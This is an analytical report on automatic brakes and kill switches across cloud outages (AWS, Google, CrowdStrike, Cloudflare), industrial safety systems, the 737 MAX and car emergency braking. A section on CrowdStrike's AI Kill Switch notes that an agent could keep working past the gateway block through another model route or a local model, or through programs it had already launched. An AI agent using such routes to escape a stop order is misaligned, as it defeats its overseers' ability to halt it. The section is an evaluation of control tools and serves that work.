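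Switching the brake off for four and a half hours was easier to justify, because it was already causing connection errors. Even if a zone failed every two years, the chance of a failure in that time would be about 1 in 4,000. The errors ended once the healthy servers were back in use. The decision came 2 hours and 44 minutes after monitoring had detected the problem, which suggests that engineers need clear rules for when to disable a brake.

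Some automatic responses were harder to reverse. After failed health checks, AWS shut down some of the servers behind Lambda, its service for running code on demand, while it was struggling to start replacements. Redshift, another AWS service, tried to replace computers whose login credentials had expired, and some customers' databases were stuck until the following morning. It would usually be safer to take a suspect server out of service but leave it running than to shut it down.

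AWS's customer support site had a brake designed to fail open by bypassing an account-checking system if that system returned an error. The system returned invalid answers instead, so the brake did not trigger, and the invalid answers locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. The AI components described in the first section cause the same problem when they return a success code with poor content.

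### Limiting how much a brake may remove

AWS is adding a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a zone failover. AWS gives no figure for the limit in its summary, but a simple example suggests how to choose one.

Suppose an application has 100 servers and needs 70 to carry its traffic. If false readings affect 50 servers and the brake removes them all, the remaining 50 receive 40 per cent more traffic than they can handle. If the brake could remove at most 30, the remaining 70 would be just enough.

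A limit can do harm when the failures are real, because it leaves broken servers in use. If 30 of 100 servers fail and the brake may remove only 20, ten of the remaining 80 are broken, and one request in eight fails needlessly. A limit of 30 would let the brake remove all the broken servers. If 40 fail under that higher limit, ten broken ones stay in use and one request in seven fails, but the 60 working servers couldn't have carried all the traffic anyway, and the limit keeps them from being overloaded. The best limit is therefore roughly the spare capacity, which changes with demand during the day.

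An overvoltage relay at a solar farm couldn't follow such a rule, because it measures only the local voltage. A load balancer can count the servers it has removed, but a separate limit for each load balancer doesn't cap the total removed across a region.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

The lease backlog continued after the database had recovered. Engineers call this a metastable failure, a term from *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021). In such a failure, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone. Brooker (2021) thinks the paper overstates its novelty, since control engineers and people who study hospitals already knew of similar problems.

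*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90 per cent of requests lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database. Requests time out, so no new answers reach the cache, and the overload continues even though the cache is working again. Operators accept this risk because running without a cache would take ten times as much database capacity.

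Huang and colleagues also give a load below which a system always recovers once the trigger is gone:

*C*ₛ = *C* / (*w*ₗ × *w*ₖ)

Here *C* is the normal capacity, *w*ₗ is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and *w*ₖ is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If each request gets at most two retries and capacity doesn't fall, *w*ₗ is 3 and the system is safe below a third of its capacity. With the three layers of retries described earlier, *w*ₗ is 64 and the safe load is less than 2 per cent of capacity. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. A system above the limit may still recover, especially if the trigger is brief.

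Engineers naturally repair the trigger first, but to end a metastable failure they must also break the feedback loop. They can cut the load, add capacity, reduce retries or restart servers to clear their queues. If they cut the load, they often have to cut it drastically. In an example from Google, a service can handle 10,000 requests a second but starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 won't stop the crashes if only a tenth of the servers are healthy, because those can handle only about 1,000.

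Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and engineers reduced the load directly in over 55 per cent. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade fit the pattern. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes one of the four, a September 2015 outage that ended after engineers paused some requests and added capacity. These cases come from public incident reports, which companies tend to write about severe outages. According to *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), ordinary protections stop the vast majority of failures.

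The October 2025 failover problem was different because the network backlog was still causing false readings when engineers turned failover off. Limiting new requests to EC2 would not have corrected those readings immediately.

### Google's emergency switch

Google Cloud had an outage on 12 June 2025 in which an emergency switch worked but the restart went wrong. According to Google's incident report, reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the outage was caused by Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. In May, Google had added code to it that crashed if a policy contained blank fields. Google rolled out the code region by region, but no policy triggered the faulty part during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. on 12 June, a policy with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds, and Service Control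 crashed everywhere.

The new code came with a "red button" that could turn it off. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25 and finished applying it everywhere within 40. That is a good result for a manual kill switch, and better than at Cloudflare, where using a kill switch caused an outage that December. But the bad policy had spread worldwide in seconds, so no manual switch could have contained it.

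Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, the restarting copies of Service Control all requested data from the same database and overloaded it. The overload took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to resolve. Engineers slowed the restarts and sent some traffic to other databases.

Google plans to split Service Control into parts that fail open, so that requests can continue if a check breaks. Failing open makes sense for quotas, since an hour of excess use does little harm compared with a worldwide outage, but it would be dangerous for authorisation, because strangers might get access to customers' data. Google also wants to roll out policy changes gradually. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks whether this will cause a future outage by leaving regions with inconsistent data. It might, but if an inconsistency begins in one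 region, engineers have a chance to stop it there.

### Restarting gradually

According to Google's report, Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, a standard way to prevent a surge of requests after a restart. Suppose 3,000 restarting programs need data from a database that can answer 100 requests a second. If they all send requests at once, most will fail, and if they all retry after one second, then two, then four, they will overload the database each time. With randomised exponential backoff, each program retries at a random moment within a waiting period that doubles after every failure. Once that period reaches 32 seconds, all 3,000 programs together send only about 94 requests a second.

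Circuit breakers also need random delays. If 1,000 programs open their breakers at the same time and each waits exactly five seconds, their trial requests will arrive together and may make the recovering service fail again.

Google advises engineers to fix the original problem when nearly every server is crashing, and then let in perhaps 1 per cent of traffic. Once most servers are healthy, it recommends raising the load gradually, which gives caches time to fill. In October 2025, AWS began relaxing its limits on EC2 requests at 11:23 a.m. and reached normal operation almost two and a half hours later. Customers wait longer during a gradual restart, but a second collapse would probably delay them even more.

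### What fault injection rarely covers

Fault injection can test failover and recovery in live systems. Google suggests quickly removing a group of servers, or making a supporting service stop responding, and watching how the rest of the system behaves. It also recommends overloading a service until it breaks, then checking whether it recovers without help when the load returns to normal. Emergency modes need regular use because rarely used code often doesn't work. Google's solution is to regularly run a few servers near overload.

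These tests are often too small and short to reproduce the conditions that make recovery hard. If a test cut off DynamoDB for one minute, few leases would run out. In the invented lease example, a test with 4,000 machines would recover in four minutes, while a real outage affecting 20,000 would never clear. Many tests also break servers but leave the health checks working. Testers should sometimes feed false failures to the health checks and measure how many good servers the brake removes.

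Random testing is also unlikely to find a rare coincidence like the collision between the Enactors. A tester could reproduce it by pausing one Enactor between its check and its update while another applied a newer plan and cleaned up old ones. However, someone would first have to suspect that this sequence could happen.

Large tests on live systems can themselves cause failures. Huang and colleagues describe a load test at Twitter on a busy day that set off a metastable failure. Engineers reduced the load three times, but the service stayed below its target until they restarted it. Google advises keeping extra capacity available during such tests. Isaacs and colleagues propose using mathematical models, simulations and emulated services to find dangerous conditions before testing on real customers.

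AWS is adding a test suite for the lease-recovery process. The tests can reproduce October's failure only if they start with a backlog of expired leases the size of a whole region's, because a process that can recover a few machines may never finish recovering all of them.

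## CrowdStrike and Cloudflare: safety tools that caused mass outages

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool, and many of the websites the company protects returned errors for about 25 minutes. In both cases, the company changed its own safety tool and sent the change everywhere almost at once. Neither outage began with a false reading, unlike the AWS case, in which failover removed working servers because its health checks gave false readings.

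Both outages were common-mode failures. Each computer running CrowdStrike's software failed separately on the same file, so isolating those that had crashed would not have saved the rest.

### The twenty-first value

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches the programs on a computer and blocks those that behave like malware, which makes it an automatic brake. Its sensor, the part on the computer, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this lets the sensor start early enough to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do. But a memory error in the kernel stops the whole computer, while the same error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program.

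Between new versions of the sensor, CrowdStrike sends out small files that describe newly discovered attack techniques. These files contain patterns for the sensor to look for and no program code, so the company can respond to a new attack quickly without changing the sensor.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike gave the sensor a new way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The written definition of this feature listed 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. At first the mismatch did no harm, because every pattern had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read the missing one.

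On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a specific value in field 21. The sensor looked for the twenty-first item in a list of twenty, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows. Because the sensor loads early in startup, many computers crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a corrected file, and staff had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online.

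### Why the tests passed

CrowdStrike had tested the new feature by hand, with 12 automated test cases and with a stress test. The automated cases all had a wildcard in the last field, as did the patterns CrowdStrike sent to customers that spring. A faulty sensor was certain to pass these cases, so a thousand more like them would have provided no evidence that the sensor worked.

The last check before release was an automatic validator, which compared the July patterns with the written definition. Both were written for 21 values, so the patterns passed. The validator did not compare the patterns with the software itself, which differed from the definition.

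According to a company statement that Publicnow (2024) reposted, CrowdStrike released the July patterns based on tests from March, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier patterns. These three reasons were less independent than they look, because the earlier patterns had succeeded for the same reason as the tests, and the validator had the same error as the definition.

Certification didn't prevent the crashes either. Each new version of the sensor goes through Microsoft's testing programme with the pattern files current at the time, but the file that caused the crashes arrived five months after the sensor version that couldn't handle it.

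CrowdStrike now tests each field with a value other than a wildcard, which takes at least 21 tests for this feature and would have exposed the fault. Some faults appear only when two particular fields are used together, and testing every pair would take 210 tests. Testing every combination of wildcards and specific values would take 2²¹, or about 2.1 million. An automated system may be able to run that many, but trying the file on a few real computers is probably a better use of effort.

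CrowdStrike's most damaging omission was not trying the file on a few computers first. If it had started with one in every thousand of the computers that eventually crashed, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. This precaution wouldn't have required anyone to predict what might be wrong with the file.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. In early December 2025, its engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The firewall had to inspect larger requests, so the engineers began gradually rolling out an increase in its limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025).

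During the release, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off with a kill switch. The switch used a different system from the release, one that sends changes to every server within seconds.

Cloudflare's engineers had used the switch several times before, and they followed the standard procedure, but they had never used it on an "execute" rule. Most firewall rules do something simple, such as blocking or recording a request. An "execute" rule makes the firewall run a second list of rules and then collect the results. The testing tool was one of these second lists.

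The firewall correctly skipped the execute rule, so the second list didn't run and produced no results. But when the firewall collected its results at the end, it still treated the rule as an execute rule and tried to open a set of results that didn't exist. This caused an error, and visitors got an error page instead of the website.

The bug had been in the code for years, but it was harmless unless someone switched off an execute rule, so normal operation could never have revealed it. The outage affected customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software and a standard set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28 per cent of the company's web traffic. The newer version, written in a programming language with stricter checks, handled the same change without an error. Cloudflare was running both versions because it was replacing the old one, and this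 happened to limit the damage.

Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident three minutes after the change. Engineers reversed the change 21 minutes later, and the reversal took another minute to reach every server. If an automatic system had reversed the most recent change as soon as the alerts came in, the outage could have ended after about four minutes. Such a system could make mistakes, since the most recent change isn't always the cause, but this change was to an unused testing tool, so undoing it would have done almost no harm.

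### What Cloudflare had already promised

Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, after another change spread through its whole network. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) promised that the company would check its own configuration files as strictly as customers' files, review how each part of its traffic-handling software responds to errors, and add more global kill switches.

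Seventeen days later, a kill switch caused the next outage. A switch that turns off a faulty feature everywhere can end an outage quickly, so this doesn't show that the promise was wrong. But every switch also adds another state the system can be in, and someone has to check that the rest of the software works in that state. The promised review of error handling might well have found the December bug.

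Cloudflare had also put the instant configuration system under review after November, but was still using it for routine changes. The company said its planned safeguards would have helped in December but weren't finished. Cloudflare could reasonably have restricted the instant system to emergencies until the safeguards were ready.

### The repairs

The two companies chose similar remedies:

| Problem | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare |
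|---|---|---|
| One change reaches everyone | Sends new patterns to a test group, then to wider groups | Checks the network's health as a configuration change spreads |
| Tests miss unusual cases | Tests every field without a wildcard | Is moving to software whose language prevents this type of error |
| A bad configuration causes a crash | Makes the sensor check the length of the list before reading it | Planned to fall back on a working configuration or let traffic through |
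| Customers have little control | Lets customers choose where and when patterns arrive | Planned to let customers of some services choose whether they fail open or closed |

Staged release is an automatic brake if a machine can stop the next stage. The machine monitors the health of the first computers to get the update and, if they fail, halts the release and restores the old version. A crashed computer can't report that it has crashed, so CrowdStrike's system has to count the computers that have gone silent. The number of connected computers normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week. A file that crashes every computer would stand out immediately, but the brake could miss one that crashes a computer in every thousand, because the loss would be within that normal variation.

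Catching rare faults also requires a larger first group. Suppose a file crashes one computer in 10,000. A test group of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no crashes, and if the file then went out to 8.5 million computers, it would crash about 850 of them. A group of 85,000 would see eight or nine crashes, which is enough to notice if someone is looking for them. Staged release therefore protects very well against the kind of fault that hit CrowdStrike, but only fairly well against subtle ones.

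The third row of the table involves a choice between failing open and failing closed. CrowdStrike's sensor can now check the length of the list, reject a bad pattern and keep running. The computer may miss one type of attack, but that is clearly better than a crash. The choice was harder for Cloudflare in December. If its firewall had responded to the error by letting all traffic through, the websites would have stayed online, but attackers could have exploited the React flaw that the engineers were trying to block. Going back to the last working configuration would have been better than either option.

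Cloudflare did not include testing the kill switch on every type of rule among the three projects it singled out in December. Such testing should take little work, because the company names only a few types of rule. Stricter programming languages catch a missing result like this one, but they can't show whether switching off a rule has the intended effect. Engineers could check that by regularly using the switch on each type of rule on a few servers.

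### Fail Small

Cloudflare grouped its repairs into a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". The company expects some changes to go wrong and wants each failure to affect only a small part of the network. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the programme was complete.

The work covered safer configuration changes, smaller failures, and the emergency procedures staff use when their normal tools don't work. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026), a summary by an outside website, a new tool called Snapstone now releases configuration changes in stages by default and checks the network's health during the release. The default matters because the engineers in December already had a gradual system and were using it for the firewall change, but didn't use it for the kill switch.

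Cloudflare says the finished work would have prevented both outages. This is plausible, since a staged release would probably have caught the December error on the first few servers. If the change had gone first to 1 per cent of servers, the errors would have affected about 0.28 per cent of the company's traffic. But Cloudflare is judging its own repairs against two failures whose causes it already knew. Better evidence would be a record of the bad changes Snapstone has stopped since May, the bad changes it has let through, and the good changes it has delayed.

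A test of web traffic might not catch every kind of configuration error. In January 2026, while the programme was still under way, Cloudflare reported that an automated error in a routing policy had caused a router in Miami to announce internet routes it should have kept private.

### When an update can't wait

Staged release slows every update, including those that stop an attack. Prince explains that Cloudflare refreshes the file it uses to recognise malicious bots every few minutes, and sends it to the whole network, because attackers change their tactics quickly. CrowdStrike sends pattern files between software versions for much the same reason. If a new attack is spreading, computers still waiting for an update have no protection against the attack while the company monitors the update on the first computers to receive it.

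A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let *r* be the chance that an update is faulty and *C* the cost of crashing one computer. Let *a* be the chance per hour that an attack hits a computer without the update, *A* the cost of that attack, and *T* the delay in hours. If the first stage is small and reliably catches bad updates, staging is worthwhile when:

*rC* > *aTA*

Suppose one update in 10,000 is faulty, a crash costs $1,000 and a successful attack costs $50,000. Staging then saves an average of 10 cents per computer for each update. If staging delays the update by one hour, it saves money overall as long as the attack hits fewer than two computers in a million every hour. Most new attack techniques are probably rarer than that. But if a fast-spreading attack hits one computer in a hundred every hour, the delay costs an average of $500 per computer, and the company should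 send the update to everyone immediately.

Shortening a stage's delay from one hour to five minutes makes the stage worthwhile for attacks up to 12 times as common. Five minutes would probably have been enough to reveal the fault in both outages. Cloudflare's alerts took three minutes, and the CrowdStrike file crashed a computer the next time Windows notified the sensor of a message between programs. A longer wait mainly helps with faults that develop slowly, such as memory leaks.

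In the December case, *a* in the formula was zero. The testing tool had no effect on customers, so leaving it on for another hour would have put nobody at risk. Cloudflare released the urgent protection gradually and the unimportant change instantly, which was the wrong way round. The instant system was available, and engineers were in the habit of using it.

A system that applies changes instantly is still useful for restoring an earlier state. When Cloudflare reversed its change, the whole network recovered within a minute, and reversing it in stages would only have prolonged the outage. Returning to a configuration that worked an hour ago is fairly safe, although a backlog can make it riskier, as OpenAI found when it released a circuit breaker in March 2026.

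A kill switch often puts a system into a new state instead of returning it to an earlier one. Cloudflare's firewall had run without the execute rule before the rule existed, and then for years with the rule on, but never with the rule present and switched off. A company could sensibly allow instant changes only when they restore a recent configuration or use a kill switch already tried on that type of target. It would release all other changes in stages, unless an attack were spreading so fast that the company had to accept the risk of an instant change.

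### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike launched an AI Kill Switch for companies that use AI agents. Two months earlier, its product chief, AJ Shipley, was asked about such a switch in an interview and said the company didn't yet have one, at least in the form customers might expect, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius* (2026).

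CrowdStrike's AI kill switch works at a gateway, a checkpoint between a company's agents and the AI models they use. After a stop order, the gateway blocks requests to the model. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the switch can use CrowdStrike's own gateway or a connected one from another supplier.

OpenAI's Control Room cuts agents off in much the same way. But most CrowdStrike customers don't own the engines that run their models, so their switch affects only traffic that passes through the gateway. An agent could keep working if it connected to a model by another route or used a small model on the same computer. As with Control Room, programs the agent had already started could also keep running.

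CrowdStrike's descriptions differ on whether the switch works only at the gateway or also on the computer itself. In an overview of its autumn releases, CrowdStrike (2026) says the switch uses the Falcon sensor to terminate malicious agents in real time and prevent them from running again, but the overview carries a general warning that it may include unreleased features. At launch, EconoTimes reported that only the gateway control was available and that CrowdStrike planned to add termination on the computer but had given no date. The product page, CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian*, also describes the switch as a gateway control. Buyers should assume the switch works only at the gateway until CrowdStrike demonstrates that it can terminate agents on the computer.

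The narrower version may also be less precise than it sounds. Shipley told reporters that a person could use the switch with "surgical precision" or shut down all AI (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*). But the product page describes blocking chosen models and providers, and lists blocking by type of agent as "coming soon". If 200 agents use the same model and one goes wrong, blocking that model would also stop the 199 that are working properly.

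An authorised administrator has to trigger the stop, and the system records the order, according to the press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026). In this report's terms, that makes the product a kill switch rather than an automatic brake. It could be very useful against one agent slowly copying files it shouldn't have, but it would be too slow for the thousand-agent cascade in the first section, which reached every agent in about ten minutes.

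CrowdStrike is also adding detectors that learn how each agent normally behaves and flag unusual behavior. Connecting these to the switch would make it an automatic brake, but false alarms would then matter much more. If a company runs 10,000 agents and the detector wrongly flags each one once every 1,000 days on average, it will produce an average of ten false alarms a day. An administrator could quickly dismiss them, but an automatic switch would stop ten agents that were working normally, or many more if it blocked whole models.

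CrowdStrike's product page and its overview of the autumn releases give no figures for false trips, missed trips or stopping time, and no results from tests of the switch. Customers quoted on the product page praise the product's visibility and controls over AI use, but none mentions stopping a rogue agent. CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Dreadnode, a company that attacks AI models and agents to find their weaknesses. This may make the agents safer, but customers would still need evidence that the switch works.

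The only independent evidence so far is expert opinion. Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik told CSO Online, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, that the switch is "an emergency brake, not a rewind button", since it may not undo what an agent has already done. Kaushik adds that its value depends on how quickly a company notices the problem and whether an attacker has compromised the security system itself. Other analysts told CSO Online that the switch looks promising but that only extensive use in live systems will show how well it works.

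If CrowdStrike adds termination through the Falcon sensor, the switch will depend on the component that crashed in 2024. CrowdStrike (2026) says its software runs on hundreds of millions of devices. A faulty rule that classified a popular coding assistant as a malicious agent could stop the assistant at thousands of companies at once. CrowdStrike could release such rules in stages, as it now does with its pattern files, and still let administrators stop a particular agent immediately.

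A customer can test the switch without waiting for CrowdStrike to publish results, using a drill like the one suggested for Control Room. The drill should include several harmless agents of each type the company uses, one of which has already launched other programs. The customer should time the stop, count the agents stopped by mistake, and check that every stopped agent can restart.

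## Industrial safety trips and car emergency braking: measured failure rates

CrowdStrike has published no failure rate for its AI Kill Switch. A chemical company that relies on an emergency shutdown has to estimate its failure rate in advance, then keep testing the equipment so that the estimate stays true. The failure rates of car emergency brakes are only partly measured. American regulators test whether cars stop for dummies on a track, but nobody has good figures for how often the same cars brake for no reason on the road.

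### The shutdown system in a chemical plant

Engineers call the brake in a chemical plant a safety instrumented system. Its sensors, logic and valves are separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day. If the regular controller's pressure gauge sticks at a low reading, the controller may keep pumping gas into a vessel that is already full. The safety system has its own gauge because the stuck one would not trigger a shutdown.

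The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. Both grade a brake by how often it fails on a demand, meaning an occasion when a real danger requires it to act. A level 1 system fails on fewer than one demand in 10. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a system at level 4, the highest, fails on fewer than one in 10,000.

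The company chooses the level based on how often the brake will be needed and how often it will accept an accident. If the pressure in a vessel would rise dangerously once every ten years, and the company will accept one rupture in 5,000 years, the brake can fail on no more than one demand in 500, which requires level 2.

### Probability of failure on demand

A brake that sits idle for years can fail without anyone noticing. The system detects some faults by checking its own wiring, then raises an alarm. Other faults close a shutoff valve when nothing is wrong, causing a false trip. The worst are dangerous undetected failures, such as a valve that has rusted open, because they stay hidden until somebody tests the brake or needs it.

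Let λ be the rate of these failures per hour and *T* the number of hours between tests. If a test has just shown that the brake works, the chance that it has failed *t* hours later is about λ*t*, as long as that number is small. The chance climbs steadily from zero to λ*T* and returns to zero at the next test, assuming that the test finds every fault and someone repairs it. Its average is half the maximum:

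PFD ≈ λ*T*/2

PFD is the average probability of failure on demand. With two failures per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088, so the brake would miss roughly one demand in 114. If a demand came every ten years, the vessel would rupture about once in 1,140 years.

More frequent tests lower the figure only up to a point, because technicians often have to switch the brake off to test it. If each test takes four hours, yearly tests leave the brake off for a negligible 0.05 per cent of the time, but weekly tests leave it off for 2.4 per cent, which is more than the time lost to the faults they are meant to find. In this example the best interval is about 12 weeks, which cuts the total time lost to faults and testing to 0.4 per cent.

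The formula also underestimates the probability of failure when tests are incomplete. A technician might feed the sensor a false high reading and confirm that the logic sends the order to close, without actually closing the valve. If that test finds 90% of faults and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years, the average probability of failure rises from 0.0088 to about 0.017. OpenAI's missed trip in September 2026 involved a similar gap, since the monitor raised its alarm but the automatic stop did not follow.

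### A second channel, and a third

The obvious improvement is to add a second complete channel, with its own sensor, logic and valve. Either channel can shut the plant down, so the brake misses a demand only if both fail. The chance that both have failed by time *t* is (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3 over the year, or about 0.0001. By this calculation, the second channel makes the brake 86 times less likely to miss a demand.

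The second channel has that effect only if the channels fail independently. They may come from the same factory, share a power supply or rely on the same technician, who can miscalibrate both. If 5 per cent of failures disable both channels at once, these common-mode failures add 0.05 × 0.0088, or about 0.0004. The total is then roughly 0.0005, and the second channel makes the brake about 17 times as reliable, rather than 86 times. A third or fourth identical channel would hardly help, because common-mode failures make up more than four-fifths of that total.

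Letting either channel trip the brake also doubles the number of false trips. Requiring both to agree almost eliminates false trips, but then a fault in either channel can cause a missed one. Many plants compromise by installing three channels and tripping when any two agree. The table compares the arrangements, assuming that each channel gives a false signal once in ten years, that repairing it takes a day, and that 5 per cent of faults of both kinds are shared:

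| The brake trips when | Average chance of a missed trip | One false trip every |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel says so | 0.0088 | 10 years |
| Either of two says so | 0.0005 | 5 years |
| Both of two say so | 0.017 | 200 years |
| Any two of three say so | 0.0007 | 200 years |

Two-out-of-three voting misses slightly more demands than either-of-two voting, but it has about a fortieth as many false trips. At a plant that loses a million dollars with every shutdown, the savings easily pay for a third sensor. Technicians can also take one channel out for testing while the other two stay in service.

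### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. The sensor in use read far too high on two flights, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. On both flights, MCAS kept pushing the nose down after the pilots pulled it up. The two crashes killed 346 people.

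These were false trips, and the action was dangerous enough to kill everyone on board. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than a few degrees. It also acts only once for each high reading, and never so strongly that the pilots can't overcome it. When two sensors disagree, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which, so its designers have to decide whether it should act or do nothing. Doing nothing was the right choice here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A brake that must still work after a sensor fails needs a third sensor to identify the faulty one.

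### What American cars will have to do

Automatic emergency braking in a car has to act on much messier evidence than a pressure reading. Software uses cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't. Almost every new American car has it. Twenty carmakers have now met a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by insurers.

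The pledge covers only low speeds, but most deaths and injuries happen above 25 miles an hour. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, therefore issued a binding standard, FMVSS 127. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* requires the brake to work at up to 90 miles an hour for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 for a pedestrian.

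NHTSA tests at somewhat lower speeds. The car approaches a stationary, slow or braking dummy vehicle at up to 62 miles an hour, although in the fastest runs a robot also presses the brake pedal. It approaches pedestrian dummies at up to 40 miles an hour, including in the dark. In one test the dummy steps out from behind parked vehicles. The car must not touch the dummy in any run.

NHTSA estimates that each year the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries. It estimates the cost at $354 million a year, mostly for software, and the benefits at 17 to 21 times that amount.

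Carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking standard, but that date will probably move. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to make it 1 September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the extension is not yet final, and the public will have 60 days to comment. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, has also asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form.

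NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, says automatic emergency braking hasn't progressed as much as expected. Preliminary tests of 2025 models found that they still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency was more hopeful two years earlier. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), it answered carmakers' objections by citing IIHS tests at 43 miles an hour, in which the share of cars that stopped every time rose from 10 to 56 per cent in a single model year. Both findings may be right, since stopping from 62 miles an hour or for a pedestrian at night is harder.

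Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension an "unnecessary delay", according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Jerry Perez, 2026). NHTSA itself estimates that two more years of weaker brakes in new cars could eventually lead to about 700 more deaths, though fewer if many models meet the standard early. NHTSA assumes in this estimate that the stricter brakes won't cause more false trips, but carmakers' main complaint is that they will.

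### Two tests for braking at nothing

FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false activation. In the first, the car drives at 50 miles an hour towards a steel plate on the road, like those that cover trenches at roadworks, which can look like an obstacle to some sensors. In the second, it drives at the same speed between two parked vehicles, with an empty lane ahead. NHTSA runs each test with and without the driver braking. The car fails if its automatic system adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration.

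A car that braked at 0.24 g for two seconds would slow by more than 10 miles an hour and still pass the test. Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero, because passengers notice braking of 0.25 g and such braking could confuse or distract the driver. NHTSA replied that instruments can't easily distinguish very light braking from wind and tyre friction, and that light braking is unlikely to cause a crash.

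The bigger weakness is that there are only two scenes. The test conditions also rule out rain, fog, a low sun and any bridge or sign over the road, which makes the collision tests repeatable but removes some of the situations most likely to confuse a camera or radar. A suppliers' association objected that carmakers could program a car to pass any particular test. NHTSA conceded that the tests are "by no means comprehensive", but said that being unable to test everything was no reason not to test at all. NHTSA is right, and the two tests should at least stop old faults from coming back, but they can't show how often a car brakes for no reason.

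### What the investigations found

NHTSA relies on defect investigations and recalls to catch the rest, and has opened several investigations into unwanted braking. According to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, one concerned complaints about roughly 400,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, and drivers have made similar complaints about Honda Accords, CR-Vs and the Mazda3. Nissan traced some unwanted braking in its Rogue to certain road features, such as railway crossings, bridges and low-hanging traffic lights, which neither of the two test-track scenes resembles.

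A software update can also cause unexpected braking in a car that has already passed its tests. In October 2021 Tesla sent a new version of its driving software to fewer than 12,000 cars, and some of them developed this fault. Tesla responded within about a day and later filed a recall.

NHTSA's main argument for investigations is that they can deal with odd cases no standard would anticipate. But they start only after drivers have complained, and complaints measure rates poorly because many drivers never report a sudden jolt, while others may report a correct stop for something they hadn't seen.

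The Alliance argued that a car that must never touch the dummy would have to brake earlier, on weaker evidence, and so would brake falsely more often. In its simulation of one pedestrian test, the car had to react within 0.35 seconds, faster than the driver behind could react. The Alliance, Toyota and Volkswagen wanted a looser standard, and the two carmakers proposed allowing contact at up to 6 miles an hour. NHTSA calculated that this would cause one more death and more than 2,200 more injuries to pedestrians each year, at a cost of $179 million. It called the carmakers' fears speculative because they had offered no figures for the extra false braking.

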